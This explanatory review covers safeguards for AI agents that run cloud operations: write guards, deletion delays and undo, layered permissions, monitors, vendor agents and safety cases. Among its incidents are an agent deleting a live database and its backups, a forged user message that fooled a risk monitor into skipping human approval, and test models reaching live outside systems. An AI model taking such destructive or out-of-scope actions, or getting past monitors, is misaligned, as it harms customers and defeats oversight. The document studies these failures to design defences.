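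The 80% figure is weak evidence about real clouds because a version guard blocks every harmless change that touches the record, and the researchers had arranged for four in five of the harmless changes to do so. In the random-timing tests, with sixteen programs making changes and a pause of 0.3 seconds before each write, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. At the higher share, 77.8% of attempts ended safely with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard.

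The condition guard can also give the agent a more useful refusal. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and the current value. Much of the improvement came from showing them the current record.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

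The condition guard's clean result covers only the declared conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside those conditions, and the guard let all five through in every trial.

The any-change and version guards stopped three of the five hazards: a newer snapshot had been promoted, an approval had expired, or another replacement of the same credential had begun. Each of these events changed the record, and so changed its version. None of the guards caught the other two hazards, a job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete and a quota running out, because the database stored those facts in other tables.

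A version guard blocks an action after any change to the record, even a harmless one, so it protects against changes nobody thought of, as long as they touch the record. It suits deleting a volume whose record rarely changes, since a needless block only means checking again. If a job's record changes every second, the guard might never let the agent restart the job, and a condition guard would be better.

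Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, combine the two ideas in a system called ATR. For example, an agent might propose an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then wait for approval. The refund would still be allowed if the customer's name changed or the limit fell to £90, but not if the limit fell to £50. ATR tests the recorded conditions that a change could affect. If something relevant changes and no precise test exists, ATR makes the agent plan again or blocks the action.

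In 210,000 runs covering refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, ATR kept all 84,000 actions that were still justified and released none of the others. A system that replanned after every version change discarded all 84,000. The runs repeat 15 cases, for which the developers wrote both the conditions and the right answers, and they used no language model. When the researchers deleted 5% of the links connecting critical facts to actions, about 5% of the unsafe actions were released.

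### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares the current version with the one the agent saw, so the earlier version number has to be stored somewhere. If the software relies on the model to supply it, the number may be wrong. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

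In ShiftGuard's replay of 3,456 proposals, the version guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on the version number the model supplied. All of these writes came from the model Phi-4-mini, which in 43.7% of its proposals gave a version other than the one it had seen. The same proposals led to no unsafe writes when the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's calls, recorded the version number as it served the read.

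Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, and the two tested copied it correctly in nearly every proposal. But the runtime already has the number, and a model under an attacker's influence might supply a false one, so there is little reason to ask the model for it.

### When the facts are in different services

The condition guard works because the facts it checks are in the same database as the record it is about to change. It can still fail when they are in different tables, as happened with the file that gained a new user. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this case by adding a search for the file's users to the delete command. This prevented the deletion when another job was already using the file, but when a job registered its use at the same moment, the command still deleted the file in all 100 trials.

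The repair that worked was a lock, which only one program can hold at a time. Both the program registering a new use and the program deleting the file had to take it first. This prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median deletion time only slightly, from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The researchers could require this because they controlled both programs. A company that uses AWS and GitHub can't make those services' software wait for the company's lock.

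Permissions often depend on another service too. When Zheng and colleagues put authorization in a separate service, 9.1% of the scripted attempts ended in unsafe writes because the permission was revoked after the check. Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in their refund example. When the refund limit fell after the check, a write that tested only the order's version went through all 100 times. Testing the policy's version as well correctly blocked the write all 100 times, but this requires a target system that can check both versions.

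Services that can't share a transaction can use a reservation. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the service making the change uses up the permit in the same step as the write. If somebody withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires. An operator can shorten this gap by making permits expire sooner, but some gap remains.

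A reservation can also keep a request valid while a person decides whether to approve it. Peng tested requests that waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budget. When the system checked the budget again on approval, every pending request failed because a competitor had already spent the money. When it set the money aside in advance, all the requests stayed valid. With 64 teams, though, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the wait when money was reserved, compared with 18.0% when the system checked again. Peng attributes the difference to overheads in the prototype. Freezing all deployments until an engineer woke up to approve a rollback would disrupt unrelated work more seriously.

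Interfaces that belong to another company remain the hardest case. *Matoi* (2026) describes a pilot on GitHub that checks the agent's authority just before sending each request, but GitHub makes the change later, as a separate step. *AID-Guard* (2026) checks authority when it records the agent's situation, when it issues a permission, and again at the boundary with the provider. It can combine this last check with the change only if the provider's interface allows it.

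### A test on live clouds

ShiftGuard's results clearly show how the guards differ, but not how often those differences would matter in operations work. The researchers scripted the harmful and harmless changes, ran them on one local database, and developed the guards and the program that judged the outcomes for the same set of tasks. Most of the models were small, but the two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, behaved much like the others.

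In a better test, agents would make ordinary repairs through real control planes while researchers recorded every change between an agent's last read and its write. The researchers would count how many of those changes made the action unsafe, how many unsafe writes each guard allowed, and how many safe writes it blocked. They could then revoke an approval in one service just as the agent's request reached another, and see whether the second service refused the request.

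Such a test would also show how many cloud operations accept a version or a condition with the request. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and DynamoDB already accept them for some writes. If an interface doesn't accept them, a customer can only check just before the call. This may be enough for most repairs if harmful changes are rare and the delay is short. If harmful changes are common, customers will need providers to support conditions in their interfaces, starting with deletions and changes to permissions.

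## Whether the damage can be undone in time

Some harmful actions will get past every check, because a rule is missing or the cloud changes between the check and the action. Some people who build safeguards argue that safeguards must prevent harm, because an alarm after a deletion comes too late. Others argue that engineers can repair most mistakes, and that repairing a few is less disruptive than delaying thousands of harmless actions.

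Who is right depends on the action and on how much time there is. Detection and repair are enough to avoid permanent loss if

detection time + response time < time in which the effect can still be reversed

The response time includes working out what the alarm means and starting the reversal. Even a recovery that meets this condition does not undo all the harm. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental firms had already faced Saturday's customers without the booking records.

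### Railway's 48-hour delay

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately, and customers could not undo it. No alarm could have been fast enough, not even one from AEGIS, which took about half a second to detect an attack.

Crane noticed the deletion quickly and, according to a copy of his post on Readwise, notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the dashboard's delay had applied, he would have had nearly two days left to undo the deletion himself. Instead, he had to wait for Railway. Abdelwahab explains that the API's deletion carried over to the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

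Railway also keeps copies at another site in case it loses a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the founder announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that the data was back. The customer could not see that the data had survived or start the recovery.

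Railway has since extended the delay to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* announced, and to the backups. An alarm ten minutes or even 30 hours after a deletion is now useful. The delay would not help if discovery took as long as in the Medicare case, where OpenAI needed up to 54 days. If an agent deletes a volume at five on Friday afternoon, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before the office staff return. Operators should therefore set the delay according to how long a deletion could go unnoticed, which is much longer for a rarely used archive than for a live database.

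### Which effects can be reversed

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's philosophy is to make every action reversible. This is a realistic aim for deletions, but leaks can't be undone. When an attacker exposed customers' variables on Railway in October, no delay or backup could have taken back what the attacker had seen.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step leads to an acceptable result at a known cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces a similar scheme to database research from 1987.

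For Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever took the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Applied to a cloud, these conditions give roughly the following picture:

| Effect | Can the operator reverse it? | Harm that remains |
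|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | Yes, with a record of the earlier settings | Errors while the change was live |
| Deletion with retention | Yes, until the retention period ends | Downtime |
| Permanent deletion | Only from a separate copy | Loss of anything written since that copy |
| Leaked secret | No, but the operator can replace it | Whatever somebody did with it first |
| Leaked data | No | The recipient still has the data |
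| Message sent | No, but the operator can send a correction | Whatever readers did before the correction |
| Effect on another organisation | Only with that organisation's help | Its costs in the meantime |

The record needed to undo an action has to be made before the action. In an example from *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The configuration then contains only the 60, so nobody can work out the old value from it. The researchers asked a model to make 600 changes to the settings and tools of an agent's own software. Of these, 197 did what the task required but failed a test of whether they could be undone.

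Classifying actions is harder than the table makes it look. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools that agents can use and classes 115 of them as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings and put 67 tools in a less reversible class. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the circumstances. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of any merge that was pending.

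### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes undo a routine part of repairing a cloud. A detection agent first looks for a failure in logs, metrics and other records. A diagnosis agent then looks for the faulty component and the cause. Neither agent can change anything. A repair agent plans a fix, records the current state and runs up to 20 commands.

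The repair agent then compares how bad the failure was before and after the commands. It measures this as

severity = *w*₁ × (alerts) + *w*₂ × (broken service commitments) + *w*₃ × (unhealthy machines)

where the weights are positive and a complete crash has infinite severity. If severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent, and the repair agent can try another plan.

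Under Chen and colleagues' rule, which they call transactional no-regression, severity measured between repairs never exceeds its level when the failure began. The proof is that each repair either leaves severity no higher than before or gets undone, so no series of repairs can raise it. In one of their examples, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

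The rule limits severity only at the end of a repair, so customers would still experience the severities of 24 and 30 along the way. It also covers only what the severity formula counts. Losing an archive that nobody monitors would raise no alert, so the repair would count as harmless. STRATUS reduces this risk by refusing commands it cannot undo and by moving files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

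The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application has internal state or has interacted with outside systems. Their lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer could change the same resource during a repair.

They tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. These are the results for the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, all with the model GPT-4o:

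| System | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.1% | 46 s | $0.11 |
| Flash | 38.5% | 154 s | $0.15 |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 46.2% | 223 s | $0.21 |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 812 s | $0.88 |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 15.4% | 73 s | $0.16 |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 1,222 s | $0.93 |

The last two rows are the most informative. STRATUS solved two problems when it had one attempt, three when it could retry, and nine when it could also undo a failed repair before retrying. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make a system harder to fix. The sample is small, though, and STRATUS solved three more problems than AIOpsLab's own agent.

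On the 18 repair problems in the other benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50.0%, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed components, which cleared the artificial faults but would not fix a real misconfiguration. The scores also don't measure how much damage the agents avoided.

### What later agents have added

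*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system that keeps the safety checks separate from the agents. The agents can propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic, and each kind has a defined way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program carries out the actions and blocks irreversible ones unless an operator authorises them. Unlike STRATUS, the system can run several repairs at once if they affect different resources. In live tests on demonstration applications, it caused no harm, while agents with unrestricted commands caused harm in 90% of incidents.

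GuardedAct, from Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, simulates each repair first and then calculates

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

where *B* is the expected disruption to other services, *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest *B* among the options for that incident, and *r* is how easily that type of action can be reversed. The researchers set *r* at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. Any action that scores below 0.6 goes to a person.

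When a repair failed, GuardedAct rolled it back successfully 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that acted directly. It sent 35% of actions to people. The tests covered five faults in one application. Under the formula, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.9, so it never goes to a person, however many services it would disrupt.

The security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) may take only reversible actions by itself and must write a script to reverse each one. An agent that misunderstands an action could also write the wrong script, so it is sensible to test rollback in advance, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and that rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

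### Why restoring one resource may not restore the service

Cloud services depend on each other, so a recovery can disrupt services that were working. Bindschaedler analysed records from the technology company Alibaba and found that restarting one service affects a median of eight services, and 177 in the worst case. The services that call the restarted service may then overload it with retries just as it returns.

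The restored part also has to work with the rest of the system. If the payment service's new release changed the format of the customer database before it failed, rolling back the program would leave the old version running on records in the new format. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) therefore puts such database changes in a higher-risk group than actions with well-tested rollback paths.

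This gets worse with time, because people keep working after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the original, which erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row somebody had added later. A more careful method merged the changes when they were in separate paragraphs and otherwise left the file for a person to sort out.

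PocketOS probably faced a similar problem, because someone would have had to reconcile the restored data with the bookings the rental firms had rebuilt in the meantime. The time available for a clean reversal can therefore be much shorter than the retention period.

### Carelessness and deleted backups

Critics worry that an engineer who can reverse a repair may check it less closely, or assume that undo reverses more than it does. *Task-State Governance* addresses the second risk with a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically.

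 The design in *Task-State Governance* (2026), which is for agents that operate graphical programs, also previews which steps a rollback would restore.

STRATUS takes more risks because it can undo its actions. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and solved most of them this way. In a live cloud, each failed attempt could cause a short outage, so operators would need to limit retries and count the failures. This work did not test whether the ability to undo actions also makes engineers less careful.

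An agent that can delete the backups is more dangerous. The PocketOS agent accidentally made the backups look unavailable. An attacker, or an agent with its own aims, could delete them deliberately, switch off the deletion delay, or corrupt data slowly until the last good copy expires. STRATUS offers little protection against this, because its repair agent records the earlier state and also judges whether the repair worked. Bindschaedler's design assumes that agents make mistakes but are not malicious.

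The best response is to separate control of the recovery copies from control of the running service. The agent's credentials, and any others it might find, should not allow it to delete those copies, shorten their retention or cancel a delay. Keeping the copies in a separate account makes this easier, and a static check can test whether any role the agent can reach could delete them. The copies also have to be kept for longer than slow corruption could go unnoticed.

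This separation can slow recovery, because a person may have to start it. The delay matters little if operators have 48 hours, but it matters a lot when an outage is costing money every minute. Operators could let the agent restore a copy to a new volume, which leaves both the backup and the current data intact. Backups can't undo a data leak or recall a sent message, so actions that risk either still need to be prevented or approved by a person.

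### Trials that would settle the question

A test of recovery has to check more than whether an alert disappears. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set 20 repair tasks on realistic applications. A repair passes only if the service handles fresh traffic for three minutes, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and protected data remains intact. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

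Researchers could compare prevention with recovery by carrying out each kind of reversible harmful action in a realistic copy of a live cloud, at random hours and without warning the on-call engineers. They would record when someone noticed, when the reversal began, and whether the action could still be reversed by then. They would then run Incident-Arena's tests and check whether work done after the harmful action had survived. In some runs, the agent would also try to destroy the recovery copies.

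One group of engineers would rely on delayed deletion and recovery, and another would have to approve the same actions in advance. If the first group lost no more data and had no more downtime than the second, and finished more work, it would be hard to justify requiring approval for deletions with a retention period. If the first group's alarms often came too late, or its restorations broke other services, requiring approval would be worth the delay. The researchers could also test whether an undo button makes engineers careless by comparing how closely they check an agent's proposals with and without one.

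## How the four safeguards work together

Backups don't help with a data leak, and a ban on deletions doesn't work when a repair requires deleting something, so operators combine safeguards. The people who build these safeguards mostly accept this, but they disagree about which one to rely on most and how much each extra one helps.

### What a fourth safeguard adds

Suppose each of the four safeguards misses 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all four is

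0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that one shared fault defeats all four in 5% of cases. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The share that gets past all four is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 0.05

| Safeguards in use | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
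| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

A company that wrongly assumed its safeguards fail independently would underestimate its misses by a factor of 500. With the shared fault, a second safeguard is well worth having, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. Halving the shared fault would halve the misses, so the company gains more by finding out what its safeguards have in common than by adding a fifth.

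Combining safeguards also blocks more harmless actions. If each safeguard wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the four together stop 7.8%. A repair that takes ten harmless actions would then be wrongly blocked at least once 55% of the time, compared with 18% for a single safeguard.

### Faults that defeat several safeguards

These percentages are invented, but it is easy to find faults that several safeguards share. Suppose somebody has tagged vol-7, the live customer database, as "staging", and the agent's role allows it to delete only staging volumes. A static check based on the tags shows that production is safe. The role allows the deletion, the approval prompt describes the volume as staging, and the runtime rules that protect production don't apply. Each safeguard works as designed, but all four rely on the same wrong tag.

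A wrong task description can undermine several safeguards at once. If an engineer asks an agent to delete the old customer database but means a test copy, a program that sets permissions from the description will allow the deletion. The deletion will also match the description when a person reviews the request or a detector compares the agent's behaviour with the task.

The four safeguards share another weakness if one administrator role can change them all. Anyone who obtains that role can widen the agent's permissions, remove a rule, approve a request and switch off the log. Splitting these powers among several roles helps, but not if the credentials for all of the roles are kept on one laptop.

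Sometimes one safeguard depends on another, so a single attack can defeat both. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a monitoring model rated the risk of each tool call, and any call rated 3 or more out of 10 needed a person's approval. The researchers forged a message that appeared to come from the user. It lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the call would not have needed approval.

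*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why extra reviewers may not help. People check software against written requirements and a model of the environment where it will run. Extra reviewers working from the same documents may examine the software more thoroughly, but they learn nothing about what the documents leave out. A monitor derived from those documents can have the same gaps.

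In one example, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of security tests and found three in which Claude models got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and accessed the live systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access, so they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The false assumption that the environment was offline had undermined both the isolation and the instructions.

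Operators can reduce shared faults by giving the safeguards different sources of information. For example, a runtime rule could treat a volume as production if customer traffic reaches it, regardless of its tag. Krentsel and colleagues advise operators to review monitors that developers derived from the requirements and to add independent measurements.

### Fixed limits and runtime rules

AWS's documentation supports relying mainly on access limits, since it describes permission policies as the only way to truly limit what its operations agent can reach. Krentsel and colleagues likewise conclude that blocking outgoing network connections and access to production credentials would have contained the Anthropic incidents and the Hugging Face break-in. But access limits can't distinguish proper use of a necessary permission from misuse.

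Noyan therefore applies controls at two stages. Before a task starts, the department's ceiling and the classifier determine which credentials the agent receives. While the agent works, a separate layer blocks forbidden combinations. Noyan prefers to withhold credentials where possible, because an agent might exploit a flaw in the system to get around a runtime check. Combinations are blocked at runtime because removing them in advance stopped too many legitimate tasks.

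In Noyan's experiment, the classifier alone removed 84.2% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the ceiling raised this to 84.4%. The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks where the ceiling removed a permission the task needed, so the ceiling added no useful protection on ordinary tasks. Noyan still argues for keeping it because an attacker can trick the classifier with a false task description, while the ceiling doesn't depend on the description.

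Mukhija and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Human Identity*, propose a similar division for companies. Fixed permissions limit what an agent can do, and a separate service judges each request in context. In their example, an agent may buy cloud services for a project. If the company cancels the project, the agent's permissions are still valid, but its purchases no longer make sense. The service can catch this only if it learns about the cancellation, and Mukhija and Gupta have not tested their proposal.

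### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Zabolotnii keeps permissions and adds a veto that depends on the state of the whole task. Under a Runtime Assurance Contract, the agent may take a consequential action only if

the policy selects "act" ∧ every applicable mandatory condition passes

An action can proceed only if it is within bounds, the information behind it is fresh and traceable, and a qualified reviewer can respond in time if it needs review. A failed or unknown result on any condition blocks the action, even if the others are met.

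Zabolotnii tested the central rule on changes that a coding agent might propose. Half of the 174 cases contained a planted fault, such as a hidden password, a link to a forbidden folder or a disabled test. The other half were harmless. One alternative checked only the stated file path and the format of the change. Another added up weighted warning signs and refused the change if the total reached a threshold:

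| Rule | Planted faults allowed, of 87 | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Path and format check | 62 | 0 |
| Weighted score, a vendor's example settings | 80 | 0 |
| Contract, first run | 7 | 3 |
| Contract, after Zabolotnii improved the detectors | 0 | 2 |

The weighted score did badly because one serious warning sign was not enough to reach the threshold. When Zabolotnii set the threshold low enough for any single sign to cause a refusal, the score led to the same decisions as the contract in every case.

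The zero in the last row comes from the cases that had exposed the gaps in the detectors. On 124 new cases, written by an OpenAI model that was given the policy but not the detectors, the contract allowed 35 of 79 faults. Two of these resulted from errors in the test setup, and 17 were faults that the detectors were not built to catch. That left 16 of 62, or 26%. The tuned score allowed the same 35 because it used the same detectors, so running both rules would not have caught any more faults.

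Another test compared the contract with a conventional system that also tracked approvals, expiry times and reviewers' capacity. Both matched two language models' labels for all 72 attempted actions. The contract may be a clear way to specify such a system, but it showed no advantage over a well-built alternative. All these tests used invented coding cases, and none involved running a cloud.

### What two cloud providers' agents rely on

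AWS and Microsoft have made different choices for their own operations agents. Until August 2026, the AWS DevOps Agent had no tools that could change a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. AWS listed this limit among its protections against prompt injection. On 25 August, AWS added an option, off by default, that lets the agent make such changes, according to its *What's new*.

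Takayama (2026) switched the option on and tested it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. AWS's ready-made role allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but the agent never uses the whole role at once. A person approves each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for only that operation and resource. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent refuses to delete resources even if a person approves.

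Takayama's first repair failed because it needed an operation that the role allowed but the list did not include. A second repair, which added a missing network route, worked after one click.

The Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which a person approves changes to Azure infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. Someone who checks only the general setting could wrongly believe that every change needs approval. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

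| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read-only by default | Set by the permissions the customer assigns |
| Approval | Every change to a resource | Azure infrastructure changes in Review mode |
| Changes without approval | Not available | Default for response plans and scheduled tasks |
| Deleting resources | Refused, even with approval | Possible if permissions and mode allow it |
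| Records | Audit log that identifies the approver, and a journal the agent can't alter | Reports of its actions, and the cloud's audit logs |

AWS relies mainly on human approval, with narrow credentials and fixed refusals as a backup. If an engineer approves a request without reading it, the agent still can't delete a database, but it could make other damaging changes. Microsoft relies on approval in Review mode and on the agent's permissions in Autonomous mode. Both companies keep logs, which help people investigate an action but don't stop it.

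Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents. It suggests that customers watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous. This is sensible if the approvers were paying attention, but a month of approvals is weak evidence of safety if they were approving by habit, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

Microsoft's access limits can also depend on approval. Microsoft says that if the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to let it use the administrator's own credentials for one operation. An administrator who approves a request without reading it therefore defeats both the access limit and the approval gate.

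AWS has since introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reported in December 2026. Also at re:Invent, AWS promoted "Trust in Depth", a strategy that combines identity, limits and observation, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*.

### Repairing a full disk

The following invented repair uses all four safeguards. At 3:00 in the morning, vol-7 has 30 GB free out of 1,000, and the database is filling it at 1 GB a minute. At 3:30 the disk will be full and the database will stop accepting orders. The agent could enlarge the volume or delete old files. In this cloud, a volume can grow while in use but can't shrink, so enlarging it costs money but loses no data. Deleting the wrong files could ruin the database.

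| Stage | What the design does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beforehand | A solver proves that no role the agent can reach can delete vol-7 or its backups, or edit policies | Hours of an engineer's time to write the requirements, but no delay at night |
| Access | The agent may read measurements, file sizes and recent changes, but no stored secrets. For 15 minutes, it may also enlarge vol-7 | If the cause is elsewhere, the agent can't fix it |
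| Blocked | Growth of more than 200 GB, a second enlargement that night, or any enlargement if the disk is no longer nearly full | Milliseconds, and a failed repair if 200 GB is too little |
| Watched | Attempts to open credentials or contact unrelated services, and the database's own errors | Time spent on false alarms |
| Needs a person | Deleting files or restarting any service | The time it takes to wake somebody |

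The agent enlarges the volume by 200 GB at 3:02. The disk now won't fill up until 6:50, so the engineer on call has nearly four hours to decide what to do next. If every change needed approval, as it does with the AWS agent, this one would have waited too. An engineer who took 40 minutes to respond would have found that the database had been down for ten minutes.

The agent then finds that the disk is full of transaction logs, the database's record of each change. The backup service should have copied them elsewhere and removed them, but it stopped the previous evening. Deleting the logs would free plenty of space, but it would also destroy the only separate record of the evening's changes, which the company would need if vol-7 failed. The right repair is to restart the backup service, but the agent doesn't have permission and has to ask.

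The engineer could also test a clean-up on a copy first. According to MarketBeat, AWS has announced a preview of a feature that gives agents isolated versions of a production database for such tests, with sensitive data masked.

If the repair takes 30 actions and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about a quarter of such repairs will trigger at least one false alarm, so ending the session at every alarm would leave many repairs unfinished. The design could instead notify the engineer of most alarms and withdraw the agent's write access only if it tries to open credentials. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines has built a switch that can block traffic to an agent within seconds. That is fast enough to interrupt a search for credentials but may be too slow to stop a single command.

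This design withstands some of the shared faults. The permissions and the proof refer to vol-7 by name, so a wrong tag doesn't affect them. If somebody described the task as "free up disk space", deletion would look appropriate, but the agent still couldn't delete anything without a person's approval. The approval prompt remains a weak point if the agent writes it, so the engineer should see from the backup service's own records that nobody has copied the logs.

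### Safety cases

An operator with such a design still has to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

For the disk repair, the main claim might be that the agent cannot destroy customer data. The argument would rest on the proof about roles, the separation of the backups, and the assumption that the agent can't find any other credentials. Writing this down helps reveal shared faults, because the same assumption will appear in support of several safeguards. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that each such argument have an owner and a list of events that would invalidate it. Creating a new role that can delete backups would be one such event.

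OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes safety cases for the company's training runs. They would cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable aims and behaviour. The proposal does not cover agents working in a customer's cloud. In August, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

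A cloud operator could borrow the parts on containment and monitoring. But an operator who buys access to a finished model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so the operator's safety case should hold even if the alignment training failed.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far ran the same agents on the same cloud tasks, with the same faults, while removing the safeguards one at a time. The closest was the study by He and colleagues, which added the parts of Soteria one by one, though not on cloud tasks. Noyan removed layers from a permission system but did not run any agents.

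Noyan's results also show that removing one safeguard from a working set is not enough to show what that safeguard contributes. The rules against dangerous combinations contributed nothing while the classifier worked, but they reduced some departments' risk when it was absent. Researchers would therefore need to test all 16 combinations of the four safeguards. They would plant wrong tags, wrong task descriptions, hidden instructions and stray credentials, and include harmless tasks to measure needless blocks and delay.

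Even a small experiment could show whether the safeguards fail together. In the invented example at the start, probably none of 1,000 harmful attempts would get past all four safeguards if they failed independently, but about 50 would if they shared the 5% fault. But the researchers would choose how often to plant each fault, so they would still need companies' incident records to learn how common such faults are in practice.

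The approvers should be engineers who run the systems in question, because an experiment with paid strangers would underrate human approval.
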